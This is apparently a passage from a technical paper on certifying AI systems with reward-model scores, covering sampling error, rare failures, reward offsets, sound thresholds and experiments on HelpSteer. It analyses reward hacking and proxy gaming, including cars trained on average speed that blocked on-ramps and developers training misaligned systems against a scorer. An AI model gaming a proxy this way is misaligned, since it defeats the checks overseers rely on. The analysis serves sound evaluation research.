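The error bound depends on which draws count as independent. Hasanaliyev and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, or 128,000 responses per model. If the proxy is defined as the average over these prompts, with rewards rescaled to 0–1, the bound gives an error of at most 0.004 with 95% confidence. If the prompts are meant to represent a wider population, the 32 responses to one prompt no longer count as independent draws, since an unusual prompt affects them all. Treating each prompt's average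 as one draw leaves 4,000 draws, and the same bound gives an error of up to 0.021. Improving that guarantee would require more prompts rather than more responses per prompt.

### Pass, fail or undecided

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a system's exact score is 0.901. An estimate from 18,445 responses could still be 0.899, and the verifier would then reject a system that meets the proxy threshold. A system with an exact score of 0.899 could also pass by chance. Both are sampling errors, which can occur whether or not $\hat{A}$ tracks alignment.

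An honest verifier needs a third verdict:

$$V(\theta) = \begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } \bar{R} \ge \tau + \varepsilon\\ \text{fail} & \text{if } \bar{R} < \tau - \varepsilon\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The chance of an error in each direction is at most 2.5%, half of the total 5%. A system whose exact score is below 0.9 therefore passes with a probability of at most 2.5%, and one whose score is at least 0.92 passes with a probability of at least 97.5%. Systems between 0.9 and 0.92 meet the proxy threshold but may not pass. If "undecided" means no certificate, keeping out most systems below the threshold may also deny certificates to some systems in this band.

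Evaluators can narrow the band by sampling more, but a system whose exact score equals the threshold may stay undecided at every sample size. They also shouldn't keep sampling until they get a verdict, because each look at the data adds another chance of error. An evaluator who plans up to ten looks can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the number of responses needed for a margin of 0.01 from 18,445 to 29,958 at each look. Repeated applications also add chances of error. If a failing system has up to a 2.5% chance of passing each time, a developer who submits it 40 times has up to about a 64% chance of at least one pass. A rule on resubmission would add little burden.

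### Failures too rare to move the average

Suppose a system gives a catastrophic response once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves perfectly. Since rewards range from 0 to 1, the catastrophic responses can lower its average reward by at most 0.00001, a thousandth of the error margin above, so a threshold on the average cannot detect them.

The evaluator usually wouldn't see such a response in the sample. The chance of seeing none in 18,445 draws is $(1-0.00001)^{18445}$, or about 83%. More generally, if the failure rate is $p$, a sample of $n$ contains no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 18,445 draws without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,150. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 draws without a failure. Penalising catastrophic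 responses more heavily doesn't help when the sample contains none.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the extreme case, where a behaviour is much rarer than $1/n$. Its frequency in a sample of size $n$ is then almost always 0, so we can't use the sample to distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

Even a low failure rate matters once many people use a system. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about ten failures daily. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss if it checks only one response per prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one response from each model by always picking the most probable next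 token, and then drew 10,000 responses at random. A language model trained for the purpose judged which responses were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

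Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one response per request but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on this model's answers. Still, evaluators looking for very rare failures need a judge that errs less often than the model fails.

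Better sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare failures, and shift more of their samples to half-written responses that look likely to end in one. Both methods estimate the probability of a failure that somebody has defined beforehand. That probability should be a separate requirement alongside the average reward, since averaging the two would hide it again.

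### Long tasks

An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. Hoeffding's bound requires as many independent samples as before, but each sample is now a whole run, because the steps within a run depend on each other.

If a run takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each, it contains 100,000 tokens, compared with 500 for a chat answer, and 18,445 runs contain about 1.8 billion. If each run lasts an hour, they take about two years in total, although an evaluator can do many in parallel. Before each new run, the evaluator must also restore the files, accounts and websites that the agent changed. All of this work is still polynomial, so a polynomial bound is little help in estimating a budget.

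The reward model may also be unfit to score such a run. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut off inputs to their own reward models after 2,048 tokens in training and 4,096 in scoring. This hardly mattered for their data, as the longest validation input had 3,746 tokens. But in a 100,000-token run, a 4,096-token limit would cover only the first 4% and leave out how the task ended. Dropping the beginning instead is also a problem, because it can change the score of what remains. When they removed the earlier turns of conversations, the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations for all seventeen reward models they tried.

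Developers can build reward models that accept longer inputs, but training one to predict which of two long runs people would prefer would require labelled comparisons of such runs, and the labellers would have to read them. A reward model trained on short answers still returns a number for a long transcript, so every system can be scored, but the training data give no direct reason to trust the score there. The score also depends only on the transcript, so if the agent deleted a file and the transcript doesn't mention it, the score can't reflect the loss.

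### A score without a fixed zero

So far the sampling error has been the problem, and larger samples reduce it. There is another difficulty that no sample size can fix. Take a reward model $r$ and add to each reward a constant that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and there the constant cancels:

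$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

So $r$ and $r'$ predict every training comparison equally well, whatever the function $c$. For example, $c$ could add 5 to all scores on cooking prompts and subtract 3 from all scores on tax prompts, and the labellers' choices would give no reason to prefer $r$ or $r'$. Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model therefore leaves a system's expected reward undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same problem across subjects. If the training data compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, they don't establish how a poem's score relates to a program's.

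Developers can overlook this because it does no harm in RLHF. Adding $c(x)$ changes the training objective by the average of $c(x)$ over the prompts, which is the same for every version of the language model, so the same version still scores highest. But certification compares a reward with a fixed number, so adding $c(x)$ can change the result.

If every system answers the same fixed prompts, the constants shift all their averages by the same amount, so the gaps between systems stay the same. But the threshold has no fixed meaning. Two teams could train reward models on the same comparisons and fit them equally well, yet one model could give a system an average of 1.5 and the other an average of −2. A threshold of 1 would certify the system with the first model and reject it with the second. If systems answer different prompts, even their order can change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found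 that rankings changed in up to 12 of 20 such assignments of prompts, depending on the reward model.

Fixed prompts protect the order only if the score is a plain average of rewards. An evaluator may prefer to report the share of responses whose reward exceeds some value, which sounds more like a pass rate and always lies between 0 and 1. Another way to get into that range is to pass each reward through the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry formula before averaging. Both can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose systems A and B answer two prompts, and a response passes if its reward is above 2. We then shift the first prompt by −1.5 and the second by +1.5:

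| | A, original | B, original | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward on prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average reward | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Share above 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average of $\sigma$(reward) | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.651 |

The two reward models give the same result for every comparison between A and B, and A has the higher average reward under both. A has the larger share of rewards above 2 with the original rewards, but B has the larger share after the shift. The average of $\sigma$ is slightly higher for B with the original rewards and much higher for A after the shift.

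Rescaling rewards to 0–1 can therefore cause problems. Hoeffding's bound requires rewards with known limits, and Bradley–Terry rewards have none. A linear rescaling preserves the order of the systems, but it requires knowing the lowest and highest possible reward. Clipping extreme rewards sets those limits, but it isn't linear, so it can also change which system scores highest.

### How arbitrary are the constants in practice?

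The derivation shows that training *permits* any $c(x)$, not that real reward models have erratic ones. Hasanaliyev and colleagues were surprised by how regular the scores are. They trained a linear model to predict a system's average reward on a prompt from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. For one reward model, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts across five language models, and 19% to 34% on mathematics prompts. They speculate that training on many prompts with only a few responses each may push a reward model towards one common scale.

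If a reward model subtracted 1 from the score of every response to a mathematics prompt, the offset would be predictable, but the model's average score would still depend on how much mathematics the test contained. The prompt-level part of the score does carry some information about quality, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mostly got worse selections of responses across prompts when they removed it. However, the comparisons used to train the reward model don't guarantee how much.

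Developers can set a reward model's zero point by training it on ratings. If a labeller rates a response 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the model learns to predict that number, adding a constant to its scores makes the predictions worse, so training counteracts the shift. A threshold of 3 then means an average predicted rating of 3, interpreted according to what the labellers meant by a 3.

With a reward model trained on comparisons, an evaluator can instead let a reference system answer the same prompts and average

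$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

over pairs of responses. The constant cancels inside the brackets, and every term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies without any further rescaling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is also something people can interpret: the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the system's response to the reference system's. A threshold of 0.6 would require the system to win at least 60% of the time. It would mean the same with every choice of $c(x)$, but it would only ever compare the system with the reference. If the reference system leaks private data, a system that leaks just as much can pass by writing better answers everywhere else.

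## Theorems on when passing the proxy implies meeting the target

An evaluator who knows how far the proxy score can stray from the target can choose a threshold that guarantees something about the target. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than $\Delta$, for any system that anyone might submit:

$$|\hat{A}(\theta)-A^*(\theta)|\le\Delta \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

A threshold of $1-\delta+\Delta$ is then sound, because a system that reaches it has a target score of at least $(1-\delta+\Delta)-\Delta = 1-\delta$. A threshold of $1-\delta-\Delta$ is complete, because an aligned system has a target score of at least $1-\delta$ and its proxy score is at most $\Delta$ lower. With a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.05 and a largest error $\Delta$ of 0.02, the sound threshold is 0.97 and the complete one is 0.93.

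Unless $\Delta$ is 0, this condition doesn't guarantee that any single threshold is both sound and complete. But an evaluator can certify systems with proxy scores of 0.97 or above, reject those below 0.93, and examine the rest in some other way. Using the sound threshold alone also gives up little here, since the only aligned systems it can reject are those with target scores below 0.99.

If the scorer's error $\Delta$ is larger than the tolerance $\delta$, the sound threshold is above 1 and nothing can pass. Sampling error also raises the threshold. If the evaluator estimates the proxy score to within 0.01, the sample average has to reach 0.98.

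Soundness requires a limit only on how much the scorer *overrates* systems. A reward model that marks down curt answers but never overrates any system would not undermine soundness, although it could reject many aligned systems.

### Where a bound could come from

Nobody has proved a bound on how far the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons can be from the target. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to definitions that assume such a bound, because in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations.

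It is possible to calculate $\Delta$ when the proxy is a score in a simulator and the target is the same score in the real world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a bound of this kind. Suppose an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less, so that the agent effectively looks $h$ steps ahead. Suppose also that, whatever the agent does in whatever state, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most $\eta$. After rescaling total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the scores in the simulator and in reality differ by at most

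$$\Delta = \frac{(h-1)\,\eta}{1+(h-1)\,\eta}$$

| Simulator error per step ($\eta$) | $\Delta$ for 10 steps | $\Delta$ for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.497 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, only the top left entry gives a sound threshold that a system could reach, about 0.96. A simulator that is wrong by one part in a thousand at each step is too inaccurate for tasks of 100 steps. The paper constructs a two-state example in which the gap equals the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The calculation assumes that the reward function is right and only the simulator is wrong, which is the reverse of the situation with a reward model.

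### Small average errors

Developers usually know a scorer's average error on some test set rather than its largest error. Suppose a reward model gives the right score to 99% of the responses that a starting model writes, and gives a score of 1 to the other 1%, which deserve 0. Its average error is 0.01, but a system that writes only such overrated responses has a proxy score of 1 and a target score of 0.

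If a system writes every response at most $k$ times as often as the starting model does, its average error is at most $k$ times as large. For $\Delta = 0.02$, an average error of 0.01 on the starting model is therefore small enough if $k$ is at most 2. Language models can easily exceed that limit. If a system makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely as the starting model does, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely.

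Laidlaw and colleagues replace the largest ratio with an average one and get a more useful guarantee. They start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy reward and the true reward on the behaviour of a known "base" system. For a system that answers prompts, write $\hat{A}_0$ and $A^*_0$ for the base system's two scores, and $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma_*$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards over its responses. Then any other system satisfies

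$$\frac{A^*(\theta)-A^*_0}{\sigma_*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat{A}(\theta)-\hat{A}_0}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the system has moved from the base system. It is the average, over the new system's responses, of how many times likelier each response has become, minus 1. The bound follows from splitting the proxy reward, in standard units, into $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A move of size $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

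This yields an actual certificate. Suppose the base system has a target score of 0.90, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation is 0.9. Reaching 0.95 takes a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations. For systems with $\chi^2$ of at most 2, it is enough that the proxy score rises by

$$0.9 \times 0.25 + \sqrt{0.19 \times 2} \approx 0.84$$

standard deviations. A threshold at that level is sound for all such systems, and with a correlation of 0.99 the required rise drops to 0.45.

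The theorem applies only if the new system never does anything the base system would never do. Sampling from a language model usually meets this condition, since almost every response has some tiny probability, but $\chi^2$ may be huge. If a system always gives one particular response that the base system gives 1% of the time, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the required rise is about 4.6 standard deviations. Long responses have probabilities far below 1%, so the bound is practically vacuous for a system that always picks its most probable next token. The evaluator also needs $r$, $A^*_0$ and $\sigma_*$, and can only get them by measuring the target on the base system.

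A traffic simulation in the same paper shows how badly a good correlation can mislead. Higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under a model of ordinary human driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting. The score for commute times fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

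### Hackable proxies

So far these conditions have concerned the size of the scorer's errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look only at rankings. They consider two reward functions and a set of policies, where a policy is a rule (possibly a random one) for choosing actions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total under each reward function. The pair is *hackable* relative to the set if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

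$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't randomize which rooms it cleans.

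That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, which is a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so the same proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of proxy and true reward functions is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if we allow all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we allow only policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only high-scoring policies doesn't avoid the problem.

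The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Rescale both rewards so that the best policy gets 1 on each and the worst gets 0. If a third policy has a proxy value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.4, compare it with a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and the worst. The coin-tossing policy gets 0.5 on both, so it has a lower proxy value and a higher true value than the third policy. A similar construction works for any third policy whose two values differ. A language model that writes a single response doesn't need to remember the coin toss, because mixing two distributions over responses gives another distribution over responses.

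For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues state that every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this slightly, because the claim fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less) all lie on one line. The simplest case is a set of two policies, which a proxy can only rank correctly, reverse or tie. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for just two policies, the optimal policy for the proxy and a reference policy, which is much weaker than unhackability over all policies.

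Developers only ever submit finitely many systems, so the finite case applies to them. But the theorem shows only that *some* unhackable proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that a trained reward model is one.

### From rankings to thresholds

A hackable proxy can still support a perfect certificate. Take three systems and a tolerance of 0.05:

| System | Proxy score | Target score | Aligned? |
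|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | no |
| B | 2 | 0.99 | yes |
| C | 3 | 0.96 | yes |

The proxy ranks C above B and the target ranks B above C, so the proxy-target pair is hackable. But a threshold of 2 is both sound and complete, since it certifies B and C and rejects A. For a finite set of systems, a sound and complete threshold exists exactly when every aligned system scores higher than every misaligned one. Mistakes about the order of two aligned systems, or of two misaligned ones, don't affect whether such a threshold exists.

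An unhackable proxy can also lack a perfect threshold. For example, three systems might have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 2 and target scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.96. The proxy never reverses the target's ranking of any two systems, but it gives the second system, which is misaligned, the same score as the third, which is aligned. Any threshold that certifies the third system therefore certifies the second too.

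The theorem about stochastic policies would be irrelevant to certification if A, B and C were the only possible systems. But suppose a developer can also submit a system that answers like A half the time and like C the other half, and that both scores are averages over responses. This mixture has a proxy score of 2 and a target score of 0.58, so a threshold of 2 certifies it even though its target score is too low. A mixture with only 2% of A has a proxy score of 2.96 and a target score of about 0.945, which is still too low. Any threshold that rejects this second mixture also rejects B.

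Suppose developers can submit every mixture of some set of systems, and the line between aligned and misaligned falls inside the range of target scores. Then the same failure occurs whenever the proxy ranks the mixtures differently from the target. If the proxy gives every mixture the same score, or exactly reverses the target's ranking, no threshold can separate the aligned mixtures from the misaligned ones. If the rankings differ in any other way, some mixtures exactly on the line have different proxy scores. Making the higher-scoring of two such mixtures very slightly worse on the target makes it misaligned, but its proxy score is still higher than that of the other mixture, which is aligned. Any threshold must then certify the misaligned mixture or reject the aligned one.

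The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports Agarwal's claim that the gap between the proxy and the target is "structural", if that means that two different rankings will conflict somewhere once the set of possible systems is rich enough. Together with the extra step about mixtures, the theorem also implies that no threshold is both sound and complete. But a given threshold can still be sound. With all mixtures of A, B and C allowed, a threshold of 2.98 is sound, because any mixture that reaches it contains at most 1% of A and has a target score of at least 0.952. This threshold rejects B, the best system of the three.

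The argument also requires the target to be an average reward, and a target like "never helps anyone build a weapon" is not one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They still advise against optimising learned rewards without limits, and recommend validating the resulting policies before deployment. A threshold on the same reward model would do little to validate them.

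### Is reward hacking inevitable in large state spaces?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, makes a more sweeping claim, that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the number of possible situations is large and samples are limited. The theorems behind it concern communication. $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ objectives until their expected values for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

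$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. That is less forbidding than it sounds. For 100 objectives, 10 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. The cost becomes exponential if the number of objectives or agents does.

Two further bounds depend on $D$, the number of possible states in a task. The first adds a term proportional to $D$ to the expression in brackets, giving $MN^2[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. It applies only to agents who first build a common set of beliefs by a particular method and whose messages each shift the evidence by a limited factor. The second is for agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. Two agents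 whose beliefs differ by a small amount $\nu$ may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples. Nayebi chooses beliefs for which $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, so with only 50 states the agents would need some $10^{21}$ samples.

Applying these bounds to reward hacking is an interpretation, because none of the theorems contains a proxy score or a system trained to raise it. The sampling bound is similar to the earlier point about rare failures. It is a serious difficulty when the target requires that something never happen, but not when the target is an average over typical use.

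Nayebi's argument does identify a way for a scorer to go wrong, since labelled data that miss a state don't determine how the scorer behaves there. A system that visits the state often could then get an inaccurate score. This produces a false certificate only if the scorer errs by scoring too high and somebody submits a system that visits the state. Nayebi recommends giving up on uniform coverage and concentrating testing on the situations where failure would matter most, which makes sense whether or not hacking is inevitable.

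### How errors are distributed among high scorers

Raising the threshold is the obvious response to a scorer that makes mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when it helps. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and ask for the average true value among everything that reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V \mid V + X \ge t\,]$$

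The answer depends on whether very large errors are rarer than very large true values. Suppose the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the average above tends to $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as $t$ grows. This is the average over everything, including whatever the threshold rejected. If instead the error's tail falls off very fast, as a normal distribution's does, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

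In a simplified case, the true value $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is 0 except for one system in 10,000, which the scorer overrates by 10. With a threshold of 2, about 2.3% of systems pass on merit, so the overrated ones hardly affect the average true value of those that pass, which is about 2.4. With a threshold of 5, fewer than one system in three million passes on merit. More than 99% of those that pass do so because of the error, and the average true value of all that pass is about 0.015, barely above the average of 0 for all systems.

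Heavy tails also undermine the penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting version. Suppose the starting version gets a reward above 1,000 with probability $10^{-9}$, and training raises that probability to $10^{-3}$. The average reward rises by about 1 or more, but the drift that the penalty measures is only about 0.013, and the other 999 responses in every thousand are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, for any average reward, however high, some model reaches it with arbitrarily little drift, so a threshold on average reward would certify a model that has barely changed.

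Their tests on two open reward models mostly suggest light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and nearly all the reward distributions looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with extremely high rewards and found none with rewards high enough to exploit in this way, though they covered only a minute part of the possible sequences.

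Light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they aren't. They give an example in which the error is normal with variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages 0 at every true value, yet almost every system that passes a very high threshold has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of these systems' average true value as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because a system with a true value of 1 needs the smallest error to reach the threshold. Either way, raising the threshold eventually stops increasing the average true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers saw true quality fall as training pushed up the proxy.

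These limits don't apply literally to a score between 0 and 1, because the threshold can't grow without limit and no single response can add more than its own frequency to the average. Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to avoid the catastrophic case, though clipping can introduce its own errors. It still matters how many of the systems above the threshold got there by merit.

### Who applies for the certificate

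Bayes' rule answers that question for any threshold, if we know three numbers. Suppose 95% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass, and a fraction $m$ of the applicants are misaligned. The share of misaligned systems among those certified is

$$\frac{0.10\,m}{0.10\,m + 0.95\,(1-m)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 applicants are misaligned, 10 of them pass along with 855 aligned systems, so about 1.2% of the certificates are false. If 500 are misaligned, 50 of them pass along with 475 aligned systems, so 9.5% are false with the same scorer and threshold. The table adds other pass rates for misaligned systems and keeps the rate for aligned ones at 95%.

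| Misaligned applicants | False certificates if 1% of misaligned systems pass | If 10% pass | If 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 48.6% | 82.6% |

A sound verifier passes no misaligned systems, so its certificates are reliable whatever the mix of applicants. With any other verifier, anyone relying on a certificate needs to know roughly what share of applicants are misaligned. If equal numbers of aligned and misaligned systems apply, and 95% of the aligned and 10% of the misaligned systems pass, then 9.5% of certificates are false. Better completeness hardly helps, since passing every aligned system would only lower that share to 9.1%. To lower it to 1% with the aligned pass rate still at 95%, the evaluator would have to cut the misaligned pass rate to just under 1%.

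The pass rates also depend on the applicants. An evaluator might find that 10% of misaligned systems pass in a trial with developers who have never seen the scorer. If developers later train against the scorer and half of their misaligned systems pass, the share of certificates that are false rises from 9.5% to 34.5%, assuming equal numbers of aligned and misaligned applicants. The evaluator will see only that more systems are passing.

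## Experiments with one scorer across prompts, styles and populations

A common threshold works only if a score means the same thing wherever it appears. Training on comparisons permits an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and we can only find out by experiment how large these offsets are in real reward models. The same problem arises when answers differ only in length, wording or dialect.

### Selecting the best responses from a pool

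Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, which amounts to applying one threshold to every response. Their main pool contained 378 prompts with four responses each, taken from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one annotator had rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. They scored the pool with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and for each model they kept 454 of the 1,512 responses.

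The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Selecting by raw score was therefore much better than chance, but with every reward model, some rejected responses had higher ratings than some selected ones.

Most of the shortfall came from comparisons between prompts. Suppose we keep a reward model's ranking of the four responses to each prompt, and use the ratings only to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. That would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. (Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because a single annotator's ratings are noisy.)

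Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to remove the offsets, but the selection got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0–4 scale. They had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, and subtracted the average reward of these responses from every candidate's score. All four candidates for a prompt lose the same amount, so their order cannot change. In the worst case, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

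Subtracting each prompt's average score can worsen selection even when the scorer is accurate. Suppose the responses to one prompt have ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3, those to another have ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the scorer reproduces these ratings exactly. The top four responses all belong to the first prompt and average 3.75. If we subtract each prompt's average, the response rated 2 gets the highest adjusted score and replaces the one rated 3, so the average rating of the top four falls to 3.5. Some prompts get better answers than others, and the subtraction removes that information along with any arbitrary offset.

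Raw scores contained some of this information, since the average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 across HelpSteer prompts. On a test of exact instruction-following, the subtraction also reduced the share of selected responses that passed an automatic check by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the estimated quality for five of the six reward models. It is unclear how much this matters in later use, because language models trained on the two kinds of selection performed about equally well.

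The loss applies to filters on single responses, since offsets of this kind don't change the order of systems' average rewards on the same prompts.

### Ranking accuracy and selection

Benchmarks usually measure how often a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. To see whether this accuracy predicts good selection across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a small reward model on the same responses. One version learned each prompt's true average rating, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and the last learned only the differences within each prompt. The table gives the results on 1,123 new prompts for models with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs.

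| What the model learned about prompt averages | Correct rankings within prompts | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True averages | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled averages | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| Nothing | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version with the best ranking accuracy made the worst selection, so a developer who chose by ranking accuracy alone would have picked it. The difference of 0.12 points is modest, but the version with true averages selected better than both others in all five runs, and in all five runs with a smaller model.

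So a good ranking score does not show that a common threshold is valid, and subtracting prompt averages does not make it valid. Training on ratings helped more, but it requires annotators who use the rating scale consistently across prompts.

### Moving a threshold to another dataset

An evaluator may set a threshold on one set of prompts and use it on another. For each reward model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the threshold that passed about 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. They then applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different responses and annotators. Here "poor" means a rating below 2:

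| Reward model | Passed, other half of HelpSteer | Passed, HelpSteer2 | Poor among passed, other half | Poor among passed, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 26% | 46% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 30% | 33% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 30% | 49% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| ArmoRM | 26% | 54% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| URM | 27% | 58% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPA | 29% | 54% | 1.8% | 8.0% |

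Pass rates may be higher on HelpSteer2 because its responses are better. But the six reward models scored the same responses, and their thresholds had all initially passed about 30%. On HelpSteer2 they passed between 33% and 58%, so these rates cannot all be correct. For DPA, the share of poor responses among those that passed also more than quadrupled.

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores, but practically none of the variation in the human ratings. A single threshold for all prompts will therefore pass most answers to some prompts and few answers to others, even where annotators see no difference in quality.

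Prompt length is one source of these offsets. All 17 released scorers in one comparison gave lower average rewards to responses to longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. A system given longer prompts may therefore need better answers to reach the same average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's only direct evidence about whole systems is their comparison of five language models on different sets of prompts, in which the models' order often changed. This shows that the rankings are unstable, but without a threshold and a target it cannot show a false rejection.

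### A reward model with a fixed zero

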